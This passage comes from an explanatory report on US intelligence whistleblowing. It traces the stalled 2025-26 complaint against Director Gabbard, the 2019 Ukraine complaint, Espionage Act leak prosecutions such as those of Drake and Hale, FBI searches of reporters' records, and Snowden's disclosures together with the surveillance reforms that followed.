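Warner said the law required Gabbard to send the complaint to Congress within 21 days. That deadline applies only to complaints the inspector general finds credible. The statute sets no deadline for the instructions this employee needed. When Dever made this point, the employee's lawyers conceded that he might be "technically correct" but argued that no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an unlimited wait.

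The accused official therefore controlled a step that the complaint had to pass, and she could block the complaint by not responding. Congress could have challenged a refusal, but silence left the employee with a legal right and no lawful way to use it. The same could happen to someone inside a compartmented AI program who accused the director, because the law does not require a director to delegate this step.

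The employee's lawyers had little leverage. On February 3 they told Gabbard they would contact the committees themselves if they had no instructions by February 6. Dever warned Bakaj not to share the complaint directly with members of Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*. The lawyers then set a new deadline of February 13 and threatened to sue. A suit would have been difficult because the statute bars courts from reviewing the director's actions under the procedure.

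They also had not read the complaint they were arguing about. Bakaj told The Wall Street Journal that it was too highly classified for him to see, according to Common Dreams. Zaid was fighting the government over his own security clearance. A judge ruled in his favor in December 2025, and the Justice Department appealed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance* (2026).

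The two sides disagree about whether the February delivery ended the matter. Dever said it satisfied the duty to notify Congress. The lawyers said their client still had the right to take the full complaint to the intelligence committees in person. The statute favors the lawyers because it lets the employee contact the committees directly, while the February delivery only showed a redacted copy to eight leaders. But the statute does not specify how an employee should brief whole committees on intelligence that an agency normally shares with only eight members of Congress, and even a director acting in good faith would have had to solve that problem.

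Under the seven-day limit in the Senate's pending intelligence bill, this employee could have approached the committees in mid-June 2025, but would still have needed a secure way to show them the evidence.

Who held the office of inspector general also mattered. According to Newsday, Fox wrote that if he received the same complaint today, he would probably find that it was not an urgent concern. He let it go forward because he felt bound by Johnson's finding. If the employee had filed after Fox took office, the question of security instructions would probably never have come up.

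### What press reporting changed

The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, 2026. Gabbard had approved its delivery to Congress three days earlier, so publication did not prompt her approval. Warner said that the Gang of Eight had negotiated with her for six months, which means some lawmakers were asking about the complaint by the late summer of 2025.

The Journal may still have sped up the handling of the complaint. Gabbard's office commented for the newspaper's story, so it knew about the story before publication, possibly before January 30. Gabbard later said she first saw the complaint about two weeks before February 7, which would mean she began reviewing it in late January, some seven weeks after Fox discussed it with her. Reporters' questions could explain the timing, but so could Fox's persistence.

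The complaint's effect on what outsiders know is much clearer. Gabbard's office published Fox's letter the day after the Journal's story, and the employee's own lawyers learned about the June 9 supplement from it. The Guardian, The New York Times and the Journal then described the intercept. At least some of those details came from unnamed people discussing classified information, so leaks followed a lawful complaint. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, responded that the agency investigates unauthorized disclosures and works with the FBI to hold those responsible accountable.

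Members of Congress may have learned more from the leaks than from the official delivery. Warner said the copy was so heavily redacted that he could not judge whether the complaint was credible. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the underlying intelligence report, Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy because of executive privilege. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) includes a February 24 letter in which the two Democrats called that claim unprecedented and asked whether the president had made it himself. They cited press reports that the foreigners had discussed Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, but said they could not confirm this from what they had been shown.

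The Republican chairs, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, read the redacted complaint and rejected it. Cotton saw it as another effort by the president's critics to undermine policies they disliked, and Crawford called the coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. Johnson, a career official, had reached the same conclusion about the first allegation before Fox arrived, which gave the chairs' view of it some support. But neither inspector general could assess the second allegation, about the unreported crime, and the chairs' rejection of the complaint did not resolve it.

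Warner and Himes wrote on February 24 that the employee still had no security instructions. It is not publicly clear whether the employee has received any since. Whoever holds the office of director must give those instructions. Gabbard announced her resignation on May 22, citing her husband's bone cancer, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026). Bill Pulte succeeded her as acting director in June and was due to hand over to Jay Clayton on August 3, according to ABC News' *Trump's housing regulator Bill Pulte says he'll hand over intel reins* (2026).

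### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

Bakaj and Zaid had also represented the employee whose 2019 complaint about President Trump and Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. That complaint stalled at an earlier step, when the acting director withheld it on Justice Department advice dated September 3, 2019.

Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, had judged the complaint credible and urgent. He told the House committee on September 9, 2019, that it existed, and Adam Schiff, the committee's Democratic chairman, asked about it the next day. ODNI (2019) replied on September 13 that the law did not require it to send the complaint. Its lawyers also argued in the letter that the employee could not go directly to the committees, because only urgent concerns qualified for that route. Congress received the complaint 12 days later.

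The 2019 Ukraine complaint moved faster than the complaint about Gabbard, partly because Atkinson alerted Congress himself and Democrats chaired the House intelligence committee. In 2025 Republicans chaired both the House and Senate intelligence committees. The 2022 change in the law worked in the Gabbard case, since nobody overruled Johnson's finding on urgency.

The House committee voted on March 24, 2026, to release transcripts of Atkinson's closed-door testimony. On April 13, six years after Trump fired him, Gabbard declassified his investigative files. In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), she accused Atkinson of interviewing only four people, relying on secondhand evidence and ignoring the Justice Department's advice.

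Some of the new material reflects badly on the 2019 employee, who spoke to the House committee's Democratic staff before filing the complaint and did not tell Atkinson's investigators until October, after the press had reported it. The case against Atkinson is weaker. He did not have to prove the complaint, and the legal definition of an urgent concern does not require firsthand knowledge. The White House's own record of the call also showed Trump asking Ukraine's president to look into Joe Biden.

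That same week, ODNI sent the Justice Department criminal referrals for Atkinson and the employee, according to Fox News' *ODNI sends criminal referrals to DOJ for ex-IG, whistleblower*. ODNI confirmed to the Washington Examiner that it had made a referral about "one or more former employees", according to *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). A referral is only a request to investigate, and it is not publicly clear what prosecutors have done with these. The Justice Department was still issuing subpoenas in September in a wider investigation of former officials, according to PBS News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas* (2026).

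Even if no charges follow, the referrals could discourage other people from reporting through lawful channels. The rules against reprisal offer little help to someone who has left the government and needs a criminal defense lawyer. An inspector general deciding whether to forward a complaint about a president or a director now also has to consider what happened to Atkinson.

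## Prosecutions of leakers and what they cost

An intelligence employee whose lawful complaint stalls, as the complaint about Gabbard did, may be tempted to go to a reporter. Giving a reporter secret defense information is a crime under the Espionage Act. Congress passed the act in 1917, ten weeks after the United States entered the First World War, and prosecutors have used its secrecy sections mostly against people who dealt with foreign governments. The United States has no single law against disclosing classified information, so a leaker's legal position depends on what the information was, who received it and whether it was on paper.

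### What the government must prove

Most leak prosecutions rely on section 793 of the federal criminal code. Subsection (d) applies to people who had lawful possession of the information, and subsection (e) to people who did not, including employees who took papers home without permission. Both make it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, or to willfully keep it instead of returning it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

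Prosecutors have to show that the information relates to the national defense. The Supreme Court gave that phrase a broad meaning in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), covering the armed forces and the activities connected with national preparedness. Lower courts later narrowed it somewhat by requiring that the government has held the information closely and that its release is at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign country. Prosecutors do not have to show that any damage occurred. In theory, a classification stamp is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this test. But according to the Congressional Research Service report *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), the stamp is strong evidence in practice, and courts tend to accept the government's word that a release is damaging.

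Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. This is rarely hard when the defendant has signed a secrecy agreement. They can show without much difficulty that a reporter without a clearance was not entitled to the information.

If the defendant passed on information in an intangible form, such as speech, rather than a document or other object, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country. This makes it a little harder to convict an engineer who describes a surveillance tool from memory than one who hands over its manual, though most reporters will want to see the manual.

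Section 798 covers fewer subjects, mainly codes, cryptographic systems and communications intelligence, and the information must be classified. The government must prove that the defendant knowingly and willfully disclosed it to an unauthorized person. Mulligan and Elsea read the section as also requiring harm to US interests, or a benefit to a foreign government at US expense, but prosecutors can argue from its wording that this condition applies only to people who use the information rather than disclose it. The maximum is again ten years per count. Shamai Leibowitz, a Hebrew translator working for the FBI, pleaded guilty under section 798 in 2009 to giving secrets to a blogger and received 20 months. The government never publicly identified what he had disclosed.

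Most of what an insider could reveal about a secret AI program would fall under section 793 or section 798. A model that searches intercepted messages is part of communications intelligence, and a targeting system plainly relates to the national defense. Both sections apply to private citizens as well as government employees. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies found in 2026 are a harder case. If the government had formally restricted those findings, section 798 could apply to a company researcher who described them to a reporter. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to use section 793 and persuade a jury that the government closely held something a private company had discovered.

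### Why motive stays out of the trial

None of these requirements concerns the defendant's reasons or the value of the disclosure to the public. Evidence on either point is therefore irrelevant to guilt, and prosecutors routinely ask the judge to exclude it before trial.

The leading precedent is the 4th Circuit's *United States v. Morison* (1988). The 4th Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and several other states, hears many secrecy cases because the NSA, the CIA and the Pentagon are in those two states. Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, had sent three photographs marked "secret" to Jane's Defence Weekly, a British magazine that already paid him as an American "editor", according to the trial judge's earlier ruling in the case (Young, 1985). They were satellite pictures of a Soviet naval vessel. Morison said he wanted Americans to see how serious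 the Soviet threat was and to demand a larger defense budget, while the government said he wanted money and a job.

Morison argued that the Espionage Act was meant for spies and that the First Amendment protected disclosures to the press. The appeals court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that section 794 already covered spying for foreign governments, while section 793 referred to anyone "not entitled to receive" the information, which includes a magazine. It also held that a good motive did not negate Morison's intent to hand over pictures he knew were secret. Judge James Dickson Phillips agreed with the result but warned that classification alone must never be enough to convict, because the act would then become "the simple Government Secrets Act which Congress has refused to enact."

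In 2006, a trial judge in Virginia hearing the case of two lobbyists accused of receiving secrets about the Middle East read "reason to believe" as requiring a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. The government later dropped the charges. In *United States v. Kiriakou* (2012), Judge Leonie Brinkema of the same court declined to follow him. She ruled that the government did not have to prove any intent to do harm, so a leaker who sincerely believed they were helping the country would still be guilty. She also ruled that a trained intelligence officer could be expected to understand the significance of classified information.

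Mulligan and Elsea found no case in which a defendant was acquitted because the public interest justified the disclosure. Some other countries allow such a defense, but US law does not.

Defendants have had more success with arguments unrelated to the public interest. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, went free in 1973 because the government had conducted undisclosed wiretaps and broken into his psychiatrist's office. The government's reluctance to reveal more secrets in court can also help a defendant. Prosecutors may offer summaries in place of classified evidence, but if the judge finds them inadequate, the government may have to choose between revealing the evidence and weakening its case. Motive can come up at sentencing, after guilt is decided.

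### Eight cases

The table lists eight of the best-known cases since 2010. The last column shows whether the material pointed to misconduct, waste or abuse by US officials, proven or not.

| Person | Disclosure | Conviction | Sentence | Time served | Alleged official wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Drake, NSA executive | Information on NSA mismanagement, to The Baltimore Sun | Misdemeanor misuse of an NSA computer, after the government dropped ten felony counts | 1 year of probation, 240 hours of community service (2011) | None | Yes |
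| John Kiriakou, former CIA officer | A covert officer's name, to a reporter | Intelligence Identities Protection Act | 30 months (2013) | About 23 months | No, though he had earlier spoken publicly about waterboarding |
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | More than 250,000 diplomatic cables, an airstrike video and military files, to WikiLeaks | Espionage Act and military offenses | 35 years (2013) | About 7 years, until President Obama's commutation took effect | In part |
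| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | A CIA operation that passed flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran, to the reporter James Risen | Espionage Act and other felonies | 42 months (2015) | About 2½ years | Yes, though he denies being the source |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian hacking of US election systems, to The Intercept | Espionage Act | 63 months (2018) | About 4 years | No |
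| Terry Albury, FBI agent | FBI rules on surveillance and informants, to The Intercept | Espionage Act | 48 months (2018) | About 2 years | Yes |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst and contractor | Documents on drone killings, to The Intercept | Espionage Act | 45 months (2021) | Almost 3 years | Yes |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Documents on the war in Ukraine and other matters, to an online chat group | Espionage Act | 15 years (2024) | In custody since April 2023 | No |

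Only Sterling's case went to a civilian jury. Manning pleaded guilty to some charges and fought the rest before a military judge. The other six pleaded guilty, all except Hale under a deal with prosecutors. Facing several ten-year counts gives most defendants a strong reason to plead guilty, so courts have had few chances to reconsider *Morison*.

Among these eight, Teixeira received by far the longest sentence from a civilian court, and he was not trying to expose anything. Still, judges are not reliably lenient toward people who reveal abuses. Manning received 35 years, and Winner, who disclosed a single report, received a longer term than Albury or Hale, who each disclosed many documents. High-ranking officials seem to receive more lenient treatment. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, gave notebooks of classified information to his biographer and received two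 years of probation and a $100,000 fine. President Obama pardoned General James Cartwright before his sentencing.

Hale's disclosures are the closest of the eight to what an insider might reveal about an AI targeting program. As an Air Force analyst in Afghanistan, he helped find drone targets by tracing their phones. He later worked for a contractor at a mapping intelligence agency, where he printed documents about the drone program that The Intercept published in 2015. The documents showed that during one five-month stretch of an operation in northeastern Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. The FBI searched Hale's home in 2014, but prosecutors did not charge him until 2019. They asked the court to keep his motives out of the trial, and he pleaded guilty the week before it was due to start.

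At sentencing, the judge told Hale that he could have spoken out against drone killings without taking documents. He could have, but far fewer people would have believed him, because the Pentagon could easily have denied a former analyst's recollection that most of the dead were unintended targets. In response to claims that the leak was harmless, prosecutors pointed out that some of Hale's documents had turned up in an online collection meant to help Islamic State fighters avoid detection.

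### Thomas Drake

Drake spent years using official channels before he contacted a reporter. He started as a senior executive at the NSA on September 11, 2001. The agency was then developing Trailblazer, a large system built mainly by contractors to sift digital communications. The agency had chosen it over ThinThread, a much cheaper system that its own staff had designed and that encrypted Americans' data until a court approved access. Within weeks Drake also learned of the warrantless surveillance program that President Bush had authorized. He raised his objections with his superiors, an NSA lawyer and congressional staff investigating the September 11 attacks. The lawyer told him the program was legal.

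In September 2002 three former NSA employees and Diane Roark, a House Intelligence Committee staff member, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting money. Drake did not sign the complaint because he still worked at the agency, but he became one of the auditors' main sources. Their classified report, finished in December 2004, largely supported the complaint. The public saw only a heavily redacted version, in 2011. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion on it.

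Drake's complaint about the money was confirmed through the official channel, but slowly and in secret. His complaint about the surveillance of Americans brought no action until The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005. Around that time Drake began corresponding with Siobhan Gorman of The Baltimore Sun, who wrote a series of articles about failures at the NSA. He has always said that he gave her only unclassified information.

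In July 2007, FBI agents looking for the Times' sources searched the homes of Roark and the three former NSA employees. They searched Drake's that November. Prosecutors never charged the other four, and they never charged Drake with leaking to the Times. But in April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts carrying up to 35 years in prison. Five were Espionage Act counts for keeping documents, and the rest were for obstructing justice and lying to the FBI. Drake said some of the documents were left over from his work with the inspector general.

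The case against Drake weakened before trial. Much of the information turned out to be unclassified or already public. J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees the government's classification system, was prepared to testify that one of the five documents should never have been classified. Judge Richard Bennett ruled that the government's substitutes for its classified evidence would not let Drake present his defense adequately. Prosecutors accepted a plea to one misdemeanor. At sentencing, Bennett called it "unconscionable" that Drake had waited about two and a half years between the search and the indictment, and he refused to impose a fine.

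The charges against Drake concerned documents in his house and what he told the FBI, though his supporters often say that the government prosecuted him for using the proper channels. The 2002 complaint probably did make him a suspect. When the Times story appeared, investigators needed to find people who knew about NSA surveillance and objected to it, and the people behind the complaint were obvious suspects. In 2016 John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, alleged that colleagues had exposed Drake's role to the Justice Department and improperly destroyed documents that could have helped his defense. If he was right, the office betrayed a confidential witness. Regardless of what the office did, anyone who complains internally and stays silent afterward risks becoming a suspect when someone else leaks.

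### Costs beyond prison

Drake did not go to prison, but he resigned from the NSA in 2008 as it prepared to dismiss him, and he lost a university teaching job. He spent tens of thousands of dollars on a private lawyer before the court assigned him a public defender. He left the government too early to qualify for a full pension and found work at an Apple store. Bennett said he would not add a fine because the case had already ruined Drake financially.

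Employees accused of leaking usually lose their security clearance first. Without it, they cannot move to a similar job at a contractor, which rules out most of the work that many intelligence specialists are trained for. Those convicted under section 793 or 798 also lose their federal pension, because of a law Congress passed after the diplomat Alger Hiss was convicted.

Legal costs start long before a trial. Few lawyers have both the clearance and the experience for these cases, and the defense may have to review thousands of classified pages in a secure room. A defendant can incur most of these costs fighting charges that are later dropped. Prosecutors charged James Hitselberger, a Navy contract linguist, with three Espionage Act counts for giving documents to an archive at Stanford University. He was convicted of one misdemeanor and sentenced to time served.

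The strain on families is harder to measure, partly because many relatives work for the same agencies. Kiriakou's wife was a CIA analyst, and he says the agency forced her out after his arrest. A spouse with a clearance may have to answer investigators' questions about the defendant. Colleagues who were family friends often stop calling, because contact with a suspected leaker could endanger their own clearances. Hale and Drake each lived for years after a search without knowing whether they would be charged.

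### Reporters' records and new cases

Investigators can try to identify a leaker from an employer's computer logs or a reporter's records. The Justice Department tightened its rules on reporters' records after a public outcry in 2013 over its obtaining Associated Press phone records without warning the journalists. Under President Biden, it largely stopped using subpoenas and warrants to identify reporters' sources. Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed the Biden policy in April 2025, though she said the department would use such subpoenas and warrants only as a last resort, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026).

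On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers Trump's changes to the federal government. They took her phone, a watch, two laptops, an audio recorder and a hard drive. Investigators told her they were interested in Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a Pentagon contractor. A week later a grand jury indicted him on one count of keeping secret defense information and five of sharing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the material concerned Venezuela and that Perez-Lugones, then 61, had held a top-secret clearance since at least 1995. A prosecutor told the court that Perez-Lugones had admitted mishandling classified information and was angry about "recent government activity", according to CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (2026).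 He appears to be the first person charged with leaking to the press in Trump's second term. The Justice Department charged eight people in his first, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026).

The FBI found Perez-Lugones without using Natanson's devices. His employer had noticed his activity on its own systems, ClearanceJobs reported, and agents had arrested him six days before the search. The search posed the greatest risk to Natanson's other sources. On February 24 Magistrate Judge William Porter ruled that the court, not a government team, would search the devices, because most of the material on them came from unrelated confidential sources. The government conceded that it had probable cause for only a small fraction of what it had seized. Porter also criticized its lawyers for not mentioning in their warrant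 application a law that severely limits searches of journalists, but he did not order the devices returned.

The administration has since pursued other reporters. Durkin Richer and Tucker reported in June that it had subpoenaed journalists at the Post and The Wall Street Journal to testify before a grand jury, then withdrawn the subpoenas without explanation (*Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*, 2026). It also subpoenaed Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist who had helped report a New York Times story about a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea. Cole was still fighting the subpoena in November, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*, 2026).

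That same month the 4th Circuit blocked an order for LinkedIn to hand over records about a group of journalists. The order covered 18 months in which they had reported nearly 1,000 stories, so it would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on the site. The judges refused to cancel the order entirely and told the lower court to narrow it (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). Together with Porter's decision, the ruling gives some protection to sources whom the government might discover by accident while looking for someone else, but much less to the source it is looking for.

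Two other people pleaded guilty in 2026 to crimes involving secret information, but neither had gone to the press. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, admitted illegally keeping defense information after sending classified notes to relatives. On December 4 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison. Prosecutors had wanted five years. He must also pay $2.25 million and give up his federal retirement pay, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026).

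Nathan Laatsch, an employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency, pleaded guilty in August to trying to pass classified information to a foreign government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*, described him as allegedly disgruntled with the Trump administration. The FBI intercepted the material by arranging a dead drop, a hidden place where one person leaves something for another. According to the government, Laatsch and Perez-Lugones had similar grievances but chose very different recipients. Americans can question their officials about what they read in a newspaper, but they learn nothing from a secret delivery to a foreign government. The law distinguishes between the two mainly in the penalties. Section 794, which covers passing defense secrets to foreign governments, allows life imprisonment and sometimes death.

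### The case for prosecution and the leaks that go unpunished

The government's main argument is that leaks do serious harm, which the leaker often cannot foresee. Naming a covert officer can endanger that officer and everyone who met them abroad. An adversary that learns how an agency intercepts its messages can change how it communicates, and the agency may be unable to say publicly what it lost. Prosecutors in Bolton's case said that a hacker linked to Iran had obtained secrets from his personal email, though he had meant them only for his family. An insider may also misjudge a program because a compartment hides part of it, such as a secret court order.

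Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson made a democratic argument against protecting leakers when he joined the *Morison* decision in 1988. He wrote that if the First Amendment protected them, one disgruntled employee could derail programs that elected representatives had set in motion. Wilkinson also wrote the 2026 LinkedIn opinion, so his concern about leaks did not make him indifferent to the press. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in June 2026 that reporters were not the department's targets and that his job was to keep people entrusted with secrets from sharing them.

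The argument that leaks do harm is convincing for some leaks and weak for others. In April 2025 the Post reported an intelligence assessment that contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard called the leakers "deep-state criminals" and referred the matter to the Justice Department. In May her own office declassified the assessment and released it to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, as The Intercept's *Tulsi Gabbard Is Hunting for “Deep-State Criminals”* recounts. Because the release came after the leak, it doesn't prove that the original story was harmless, but it suggests that the administration objected in large part because the story was embarrassing.

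The democratic argument would be stronger if the government enforced the rule consistently. Agencies sent the Justice Department 120 reports of suspected criminal leaks in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to figures obtained by the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood. The Trump administration charged eight people with leaking to the press over its four years. Many more leaks never lead to a report, because senior officials routinely give reporters secrets to promote a policy or damage a rival. The law professor David Pozen argued in 2013 that the government tolerates most leaking because its leaders find it useful. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, supporting a pardon for Morison in 1998, wrote that "an evenhanded prosecution of leakers could imperil an entire administration." President Clinton granted the pardon as he left office.

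Tolerance is only one reason for the low number of prosecutions. Hundreds of people may have read a widely distributed report, so the source can be hard to identify, and an agency may prefer to give up a case rather than confirm in court that a story was accurate. But these obstacles also favor senior officials, who can describe a secret over lunch and leave no record. Junior employees usually need documents to be believed, and documents leave traces. When the NSA looked into the report Winner had mailed to The Intercept, it found that only six people had printed it, and that she was the only one who had emailed the publication from her work computer.

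## Edward Snowden's disclosures and the reforms that followed

Edward Snowden publicly named himself as the source of the NSA leaks on June 9, 2013, four days after the first story from his documents appeared, in a video recorded in a Hong Kong hotel. He was 29 and had worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the NSA, most recently Booz Allen Hamilton in Hawaii. Americans learned from his documents that the NSA was collecting records of most of their phone calls. That program ended within seven years, but the other main program he exposed, which collects messages from internet companies, has grown.

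### What Snowden gave to journalists

Snowden first approached Glenn Greenwald, a Guardian columnist, in December 2012. Greenwald did not know how to set up a secure channel, so Snowden turned to the filmmaker Laura Poitras, who brought in the journalist Barton Gellman. On May 21, 2013, Snowden sent Poitras and Gellman the keys to an encrypted archive of about 50,000 documents, according to *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026). Greenwald first read the archive on the flight to Hong Kong.

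The archive contained court orders, training slides, internal reviews and papers from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. News organizations published documents from it until May 2019. Besides covering the two programs that dominated the American debate, their stories revealed that the NSA had tapped the private cables Google and Yahoo each used to link their overseas data centers, worked to weaken commercial encryption, and spied on allied governments.

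On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The program covered the calls of most Americans, under an order that the court renewed about every 90 days, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that reviews counterterrorism programs.

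The legal basis for collecting call records in bulk was section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant to" an authorized investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the whole collection. An analyst began with a "seed" number that officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, retrieved every number in contact with it, and could repeat the step twice more. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, two steps reach 5,625 numbers and three reach more than 420,000.

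Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, covers the content of emails, calls and other messages. Ordinarily the government must show the surveillance court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under section 702, the court instead approves a set of rules once a year. The agencies then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, and order companies such as Google and Microsoft to hand over the targets' messages. Early news stories called this program PRISM, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said that was the name of a database.

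When an American writes to a target of section 702 surveillance, the government collects that message too. The FBI may later search the stored messages for that American's name without a warrant. Most of the argument over section 702 since 2013 has been about these searches rather than the collection itself.

### The overseers who already knew

Some of the government's overseers knew about each program. The surveillance court had approved the phone program since 2006, and by the summer of 2013, 14 judges had signed 34 orders. The intelligence and judiciary committees had received briefings. Officials had kept nearly all the lawyers out of the Bush administration's original surveillance program, but the phone program's overseers knew about it and mostly accepted it.

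The court had found serious violations. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records every day against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, only about 1,900 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton restricted the program until the agency fixed the problem. His orders were classified, so the public and most of Congress did not know about the violations.

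Members of Congress who objected could not publicly explain why. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden said on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not describe the interpretation. That year the House Intelligence Committee held briefings but did not circulate the government's written description of the program to other members before they voted to renew section 215. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered, and then, "not wittingly." Wyden, who had sent him the question the day before, knew the answer was false but could not lawfully tell the audience.

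The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) might have started a debate, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, took office only a week before the Guardian's first story. A week after that story, thirteen senators asked the board to investigate both programs and produce an unclassified report.

### How the phone program ended

Officials first defended the programs by citing their results. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that they had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checked this claim against classified files and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the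 program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. Three of the five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program. The board recommended that the government end it, over the dissents of Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook.

The board could only advise, but a court soon reached the same legal conclusion. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued within a week of the Guardian's story. As a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the published order, it could show that the government had its records. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the program exceeded section 215. The judges reasoned that if every call record in the country was relevant to an investigation, the word "relevant" set no limit. The government argued that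 Congress had approved its reading by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The court replied that Congress could hardly have approved an interpretation unknown to many of its members and the entire public. It did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and it left the program running because section 215 was due to expire within weeks.

That expiry date forced Congress to vote. Section 215 lapsed on June 1, 2015, and President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval for each search term. The agency could follow contacts for two steps instead of three. The bulk collection stopped that November.

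The USA FREEDOM Act also changed the surveillance court. Judges had previously heard only from the government. The act required them to appoint an outside advocate with a security clearance when a case raised a novel or significant legal question, unless they found an appointment inappropriate. Judges decided whether a question was significant, and an advocate who lost could not appeal. A 2024 amendment requires advocates to take part in every annual section 702 proceeding, according to a 2026 PCLOB staff report. The act also required the government to review the court's important opinions for public release.

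The replacement phone program did not last long either. In 2017 the NSA had only 40 targets but received 534 million call records, many of them duplicates. In 2018 it announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to hold. It deleted everything it had collected under the new law since 2015, and it stopped using the program in early 2019. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

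In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a federal appeals court reviewed the one case that officials had held up as a success of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, was in prison for conspiring to send money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He learned that the program had played a part in his case only because an FBI official cited it to Congress while defending the program after Snowden's leak. The judges held that the bulk collection had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional, but they upheld Moalin's conviction because the phone records had not tainted the evidence against him. They added that the classified record did not support any contrary impression left by officials' public statements. The ruling came too late to affect the program, but it undermined the government's best public example of the program's value.

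### The European rulings on data transfers

Snowden's documents also had legal effects in Europe, where the law forbids companies to send personal data to countries that protect it inadequately. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in June 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement under which thousands of companies moved data across the Atlantic. The court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, ruling that section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no proper way to challenge it.

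Because American companies needed a new agreement, European judges had an influence over US surveillance that foreign citizens had never had through Congress. In 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to limit their collection to what was necessary and proportionate, and he created a review court inside the Justice Department to hear complaints from Europeans. The European Union accepted these terms in 2023. A lower EU court upheld the arrangement in September 2025 against a challenge from a French legislator, who appealed.

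The new protections are vulnerable because they rest on an executive order, which a president can revoke. The European Union also relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to check compliance, but President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. Its staff produced the 2026 report on section 702.

### What happened to section 702

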